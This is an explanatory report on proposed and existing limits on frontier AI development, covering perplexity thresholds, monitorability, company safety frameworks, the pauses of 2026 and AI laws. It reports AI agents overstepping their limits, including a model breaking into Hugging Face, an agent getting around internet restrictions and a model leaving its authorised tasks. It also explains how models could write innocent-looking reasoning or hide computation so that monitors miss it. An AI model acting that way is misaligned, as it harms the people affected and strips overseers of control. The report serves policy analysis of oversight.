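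| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 44% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
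| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score evidently go with large changes in ability. That supports Pachocki's claim that perplexity tracks something important, but it also makes a safe limit hard to choose. The first ChatGPT and a model that solves open mathematical problems differ by only about 0.23, and a modest measurement error could cover a good part of that difference. For example, if a new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, GPT-4's score would rise from 0.91 to 1.01, which is more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no change in the quality of its predictions.

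OpenAI changed tokenizers after GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but says OpenAI admits it has little test data.

The figures also show that perplexity can miss large gains in capability. Thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years separate them. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other work after pretraining. Epoch AI's index sped up during the same period. Under a limit based on perplexity alone, the two models would have counted as about equally capable. The new tokenizer could explain part of the similarity, but Pachocki himself concedes that perplexity doesn't account for advances outside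 pretraining.

In the essay for OpenAI, he concedes three other weaknesses. Developers use different training and test data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Predicting text also isn't a task anyone cares about for its own sake. Finally, nobody knows how low the score can go, because part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model.

That unknown floor would make it hard to space out successive limits. Suppose the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.60. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would then remove half of a model's avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. If the floor were 0.30, the second step would remove an eighth of the remaining avoidable error. A regulator who set limits at equal intervals might allow larger and larger leaps without knowing it.

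Pachocki is confident that further progress on perplexity will bring new abilities. Thezvi accepts that the mathematical breakthroughs happened but asks how much lower perplexity contributed to them, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. If perplexity and abilities merely improved together in the past, they could stop doing so once developers have a reason to keep perplexity high while increasing abilities.

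Perplexity still has one advantage over a list of tests because it might reveal progress before anyone knows what the new abilities are. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but considered it much better than compute alone. One reason was that more efficient use of compute seems to account for much of the acceleration in AI research. Perplexity reflects efficiency gains that improve pretraining, whereas a compute threshold doesn't.

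### Who can check the number

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because they would need the models, the internal code and the details of the calculation.

Microsoft has come closest. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, which Suleyman said was roughly similar to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. In the statement thezvi quotes, Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the data a special case. The result shows that two developers can share a test, but Microsoft measured its own model, so it isn't an independent check of OpenAI's scores.

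One of the four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November could also recalculate the scores, if given suitable access. The assessors can get access to model checkpoints (saved versions from training) and to training and evaluation data, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI hasn't announced that any of them will recalculate the scores.

Thezvi wants Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their own figures, even if nobody can compare them across companies at first, because the trend within one company would be informative. He says Anthropic prefers capability tests but hasn't named a concrete alternative. He also acknowledges that Anthropic faces a legal obstacle. It is in a quiet period until 14 December after selling shares to the public, and new figures could expose it to claims that they should have been in its prospectus.

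Verification would matter much more under a limit than it does now. A lower score means a stronger model, so a limit of 0.75 would forbid models that score below 0.75. A developer close to the limit would want a higher score, and could easily get one by switching to a tokenizer that makes fewer tokens or submitting an earlier checkpoint. It could also train on less material that resembles the test, so that the model predicts the test text poorly but remains strong elsewhere. An independent body would probably have to keep the test data secret, choose the unit of measurement and run the test itself.

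### Monitorability as the condition for going further

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would stop at a perplexity limit only until they could show that they understood and monitored their models well enough. In OpenAI's post of 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, say that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing and why.

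OpenAI's main method so far is chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and people or other software check the working for signs of bad intentions. During training, the developer rewards the result but doesn't supervise the working, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the working from customers in its first reasoning product, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it.

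The method is becoming less reliable. Pachocki gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, many of which the developer has to supervise.
- They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

Brockman, quoted in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, gave a version of the last reason when he said that advanced models may do more of their computation without showing it. A perplexity limit and a monitorability condition might therefore belong together, because progress in pretraining both lowers perplexity and lets a model do more thinking that no monitor can read. Falling perplexity could be a useful sign that models are becoming harder to monitor, even if it is a poor measure of intelligence.

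Pachocki's example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He hopes monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity will help. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

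Evaluators could train copies of a model to misbehave secretly, perhaps by slipping security flaws into code, and count how many the monitor catches. A standard might require it to catch 95 out of 100 while raising few false alarms. People could check that number, but planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises by itself. A developer that needed to pass could also train its model to write innocent-looking reasoning. This would improve the score but make the monitor useless, which is why OpenAI tries not to supervise its models' reasoning.

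Apollo Research, one of the four outside assessors, will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. One of the claims it will assess is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt at subversion. Thezvi reports that Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information. The assessment should be useful evidence about how well models' reasoning can be monitored, but OpenAI hasn't said that any threshold depends on it.

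### What the proposal leaves open

OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit. Exame explains that the 0.68–0.70 window is an extrapolation of where new abilities may appear, not the ceiling that Pachocki wants the industry to adopt. Every developer is likely to prefer a particular figure, partly for commercial reasons. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76, which would be past a limit of 0.80, while a limit of 0.70 would let rivals catch up as OpenAI waited at the limit.

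There is no date either, yet Pachocki thinks the burst of pretraining advances he warns about could come as soon as 2027, and he doubts monitoring will improve fast enough to keep up. If he is right, the companies have little time to agree on a unit, a test set and a number, and a limit agreed after the burst would be much less useful.

In their November post, Altman and Brockman also call for limiting superintelligence relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Perplexity doesn't measure this. Its scale has no mark for human intelligence, so a score of 0.65 doesn't show how far a model exceeds a person. Altman called such limits "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and said that monitorability and alignment would be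 the limiting factors in the near term.

OpenAI has become less specific about who would enforce a limit. In 2023, it wanted an international authority for projects above a threshold of capability or compute, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In September 2026, Pachocki called for "widely mandated safety bars" and suggested outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies as enforcers. In his November essay, he asks developers to commit to common limits, and Altman and Brockman ask for shared standards in their post, but neither text names an enforcer. The change may only reflect the different purposes of these texts. But Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting the standards will "require some degree of judgment", and if nobody else is assigned to interpret them, each developer will judge its own model.

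## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

The largest developers already judge their own models under rules they wrote themselves. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks usually consist of if-then commitments: if a model has ability X, the company must have safeguard Y in place, or pause work until it does.

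### If-then commitments and the Seoul pledge

A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release the model only if determined people would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer would also have to store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development as soon as warning signs appear, before any model has the ability.

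People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on a commitment like this. Someone who thinks no model will ever help a weapon-maker much gives up little by promising to stop if one does. The primer's author, who helped develop the idea in 2023, also hoped companies would try out rules that regulators could later enforce.

An if-then commitment only takes effect if somebody notices that its condition has been met. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

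At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to have frameworks of this kind by the Paris summit of February 2025. The companies were to set thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors", and each could decide which actors counted as trusted. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are among those that published a framework. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and described its framework as "a living document".

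*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) welcomes the frameworks but objects that companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. Governments don't let food or drug manufacturers be the sole judges of their products' safety. The paper calls for independent bodies to help set the thresholds, with a margin of safety, as well as check them. The companies' best defence is that hardly anyone else had written down a threshold, as Schwab and colleagues found when they surveyed government bans.

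### One threshold, from test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can, for instance, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

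OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a model rated High before release and, for cybersecurity, before large-scale use inside the company. A model rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Before OpenAI decides whether to release a model, its staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews both reports and judges how much risk remains. It can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's top leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions, and the board can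 overrule them, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

Early in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights. Pausing this work before the tests were conclusive was the cautious choice. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

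A model can reach the highest threshold and still go on sale within days. This doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's framework, because the promised halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, which it hadn't done in April 2025. OpenAI developed the stricter security measures while it was developing Astra, so it had a strong commercial interest in a standard that Astra could meet. It may still have chosen a strict standard, but customers have to take its word for that.

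Who does the testing is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team still exists.

### What triggers a halt

OpenAI's trigger is a Critical ability for which it hasn't yet specified safeguards. Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability level" and sets an early-warning threshold below it to give itself time to prepare. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025. Google announced that it was speeding up its safeguards and that a revised model might reach the critical level within months. It didn't stop work, and an early warning doesn't require it to.

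Anthropic used to have the clearest trigger for extra safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels, modelled on those for biological laboratories. A level-3 model was one that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use a biological weapon. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, explains that a model at that level needed extra protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic couldn't provide this immediately, it had to find a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release.

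The policy influenced at least one release. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. He delayed the release, although he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and rivals were preparing their own launches. He called the decision "painful". After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The episode shows that staff could use the policy to interrupt a launch, but not whether Anthropic would have accepted a delay of months if the tests had confirmed their fears.

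On 24 February 2026, Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

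The case for the change is that a pause by one company doesn't make the world much safer if an equally capable rival carries on, and might make things worse if the rival is less careful. But a company can nearly always say its lead isn't significant, and Amodei himself says that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The new rule is also weakest when the race is closest, which is when a developer has most reason to cut corners. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused work later in the year, although Anthropic's own policy no longer obliged it to, so Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, turned out to be wrong when it headlined its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

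### Whether the rules cover training

These frameworks apply mainly to the release of models. Altman acknowledged this in September, saying that the older frameworks had served their purpose but concentrated on finished models, according to The Free Press Journal. He wanted the industry to shift its attention to development.

OpenAI now writes a safety case before any major run of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries use them too. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that structured safety documents should be compulsory before such a run continues, but concedes that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for an aircraft or a reactor. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18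 November, it also describes its safeguards for research and internal deployment.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under California law and the EU's code of practice, makes weaker commitments on training than its *Preparedness Framework*. It does set a much lower threshold for serious harm: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, rather than thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to models in internal use. The promise to halt development at Critical is instead in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as its own approach and says may go beyond what the law requires.

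In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches points out that the rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, and that Anthropic decides which projects count as safety. Safety work will often be hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. A better way to find bugs in training code, for example, helps with both.

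### How a company may change its own rule

The three companies can rewrite their frameworks at any time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for updating the policy and conditions for halting development among the elements these documents share. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's general counsel, head of safety systems and chief information security officer are among those who may propose changes to its framework. The company formally assesses the framework at least once a year.

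OpenAI also gave itself a way to relax its requirements without a rewrite. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says that it may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to do four things:

1. confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly
3. assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
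4. keep its own safeguards at a more protective level

This clause still seems to be in force. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates from 2023, but it doesn't appear to have published a replacement. Its September post on Astra still linked to the 2025 announcement.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 60%. OpenAI could argue that anyone it turned away would simply use the rival's model, so its extra strictness mostly inconveniences honest customers. It could then lower its own figure to 80% and still be more protective than the rival. The argument has some merit, but an attacker banned by one company would now have a second model with weaker safeguards to try. A third developer could then cite OpenAI's 80% to justify weakening its own safeguards.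 If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer would largely set the standard for all of them. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, but it would decide for itself whether it had met the other three conditions.

Google DeepMind's framework contains a vaguer version of the same reservation, saying that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. With Anthropic's exception for close races, all three companies' policies now make some part of their limits depend on their competitors, which is Fauchet's criticism of voluntary limits.

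### The pauses of 2026

Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work several times in 2026.

| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Until the work met them | A possible Critical result in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | Two weeks | Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in |
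| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent that got around internet restrictions |
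| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Poor results in safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident; security and alignment work |

The August pauses at OpenAI were broader than the table shows. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that many research projects related to Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold on 18 August. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff couldn't resume this work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

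OpenAI also now requires new monitoring software for reinforcement learning on all its most capable models. Constantin reports that the software examines a model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This adds about 20% to the computing power needed, so a training run that would have occupied 100 machines for a month needs about 120.

Anthropic described its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's September pause was the widest. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It set no date for resuming. Days later, Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorised tasks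 in internal tests.

Anthropic's November delay in training its latest AI model is unusual because no incident prompted it. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company would use the time to better secure its weights and align its models, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Asianet Newsable adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 extra employees to such work and said it had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

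It is hard to say how much of a sacrifice these pauses were. As Amodei argues, six weeks is substantial when competitors are only a few months apart. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Investors evidently weren't alarmed by the delay, since the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, but the rise doesn't prove they liked it, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Holding back the Mythos model from February to June was probably a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic. Amodei later wrote that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

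Companies have stopped work more often and for longer than a cynic might have predicted, but they chose when to stop, how much work to stop and when they had done enough to restart. Only OpenAI's August pauses had a clear link to a threshold in a published framework, and OpenAI attributed even those partly to a wider tightening of its standards. Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed its pretraining. A reader of the frameworks alone would have predicted few of these decisions.

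This discretion lets a company react within days to a danger that nobody foresaw, and a rule with a fixed trigger might not have caught an agent getting around internet restrictions. But it protects the public only while the people in charge want to stop and can bear the losses. The blogger thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. The pauses whose length is known were shorter than the usual gap between competitors, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if it needed to stop for a year and expected to lose its position.

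### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 was an attempt to get several companies to make the same promises. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the people who signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. It sets out four layers of oversight:

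1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same things
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

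The accord covers training, which is an advance on frameworks that concentrate on release, but each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits while meeting quite different standards. The signatories promised to meet regularly to work out common standards and acknowledged that the measures might eventually become law.

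For now the accord has no legal force. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees the accord as a change of direction. In June, the president had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before their release. The firm's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the new approach as light regulation. On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

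The force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates, which the accord had lacked. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, when the companies are also due to have announced a process for putting their internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date.

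These dates make the accord easier to check. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the companies have not agreed on any AI ability that would require them to stop training, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

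## Limits already in law, and what a breach costs

Some laws, unlike the accord, set penalties for a breach. The European Union, California and China already have binding rules for AI developers, and laws in New York and Illinois start to apply on 1 January 2027. None of these laws bans developers from building a particular capability. The EU bans certain uses and requires developers of the most powerful models to manage the risks. China controls what AI services may offer the public, and the three US states mostly require developers to follow safety frameworks that the developers wrote themselves.

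| Law | Applies to | Main rule | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (since February 2025) | Anyone who sells or uses AI systems in the EU | Bans listed practices, such as social scoring | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
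| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same developers as in California | The same framework duty | Financial regulator and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
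| Illinois' SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | The same developers as in California | The same framework duty, an annual audit and a disclosure filing | Attorney general, with the emergency management agency for filings | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's measures on generative AI (since August 2023) | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Lawful training data, no banned content, security assessments for influential services | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Fines under other laws, and suspension of the service |

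### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices. Nobody may sell or use AI in the EU to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, to give people a social score that leads to unjustified treatment, or to predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. Using AI to read employees' emotions is also illegal, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who installed software for that purpose would breach Article 5, but a developer wouldn't breach it just by training a general-purpose model that can recognise facial expressions. Article 99 sets the act's highest fines for these practices.

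A separate chapter covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue for an exception, and the Commission can designate models below it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU covers more models than any US state and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

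Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and shouldn't proceed if a model fails them. So developers set their own limits in Europe too, but the act itself requires them to reduce risk, so the Commission can find that a developer hasn't done enough even if it followed its own criteria.

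Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover for ignoring such a request, refusing access, or breaching the duties intentionally or negligently. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

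The act leaves a large gap as a limit on development because it excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The Commission probably could not act against a company that trained a dangerous model in California and never offered it to Europeans. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Even so, the EU has gone further than other governments that have no frontier developer of their own. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body they found lacked the power to act on its results.

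### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which avoids the undercount that comes from looking only at pretraining. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

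The statute's definition of catastrophic risk resembles a list of red lines. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
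- evades the control of its developer or user

But SB 53 doesn't forbid anyone to build a model that poses these risks. It requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The thresholds for dangerous capabilities are those "used by the large frontier developer", so a company that sets them high has less to comply with.

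This gives developers a reason to be vague. Suppose one company promises in its framework to stop training within 24 hours if a model passes a particular hacking test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both carry on training, the attorney general has a good case against the first company and almost none against the second. California has improved on purely voluntary frameworks by making promises enforceable, but this has also made precise promises riskier to give.

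It is unclear whether California's SB 53 covers OpenAI's promise to halt development at a Critical capability, because the promise appears in the *Preparedness Framework* and not in the document OpenAI designates for compliance with the law. If OpenAI broke the promise, it could argue that the law covers only the designated document. The attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and that the *Preparedness Framework* fits that definition. No court appears to have settled the question. OpenAI would have a weaker defense if it had lied about keeping the promise, because SB 53 separately forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

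Developers can also change their frameworks without anyone's permission, though they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but it gave no official the power to refuse such a change.

The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce it. The clause applies only to large developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has less than $500 million in revenue could therefore train a frontier model and breach those duties without facing this penalty.

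Supporters of SB 53 could fairly answer that its stated intent is to "create more transparency", not to stop development. The legislature found that some developers weren't reporting enough. A developer's framework must address ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. Customers, journalists and researchers can compare what companies promise on each, but they can't see the summaries of risks from internal use, which go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

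New York largely copied California. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. That authority may matter more than the higher penalty for repeat violations, because a regulator that can write rules might be able to require more precise frameworks without a new statute.

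Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, from 1 January 2027 no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. This is closer to business registration than to licensing, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what its models can do, and the act gives the state no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

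Illinois will not require developers to write and follow a framework until 2028, when it will also begin requiring annual audits by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require such audits.

### How the bills lost their hardest limits

Legislators have considered firmer limits. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments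 that brought the act into line with California's current law, which has no such ban.

The penalties also shrank. Changes to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that New York's act originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before Hochul announced the lower figures.

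CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Support from AI companies probably helped. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and drew only five votes against it in the Senate. A law that large developers support can still be useful, especially against a competitor that would otherwise ignore its own framework. But their support suggests that they don't expect it to prevent much of what they plan to do.

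### China's rules on public services

China's main binding rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Companies must get their training data lawfully and prevent output that Chinese law prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

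In practice this gives Chinese officials more control over the launch of a chatbot than American officials have, but they use it mainly to control content. The measures set no threshold for hacking ability or help with weapons. They also exclude research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so China, like the EU, regulates what reaches users much more than what developers train.

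The measures refer to other laws for penalties. A serious breach of the law on personal information, for example, can cost a company 5% of its previous year's turnover. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can issue a warning or order the company to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

### The federal government's voluntary review

The US government has no comparable statute for frontier models. It came closer to compulsory review in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying a process for releasing models "after they've been proven safe". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", a reference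 to the agency that approves medicines.

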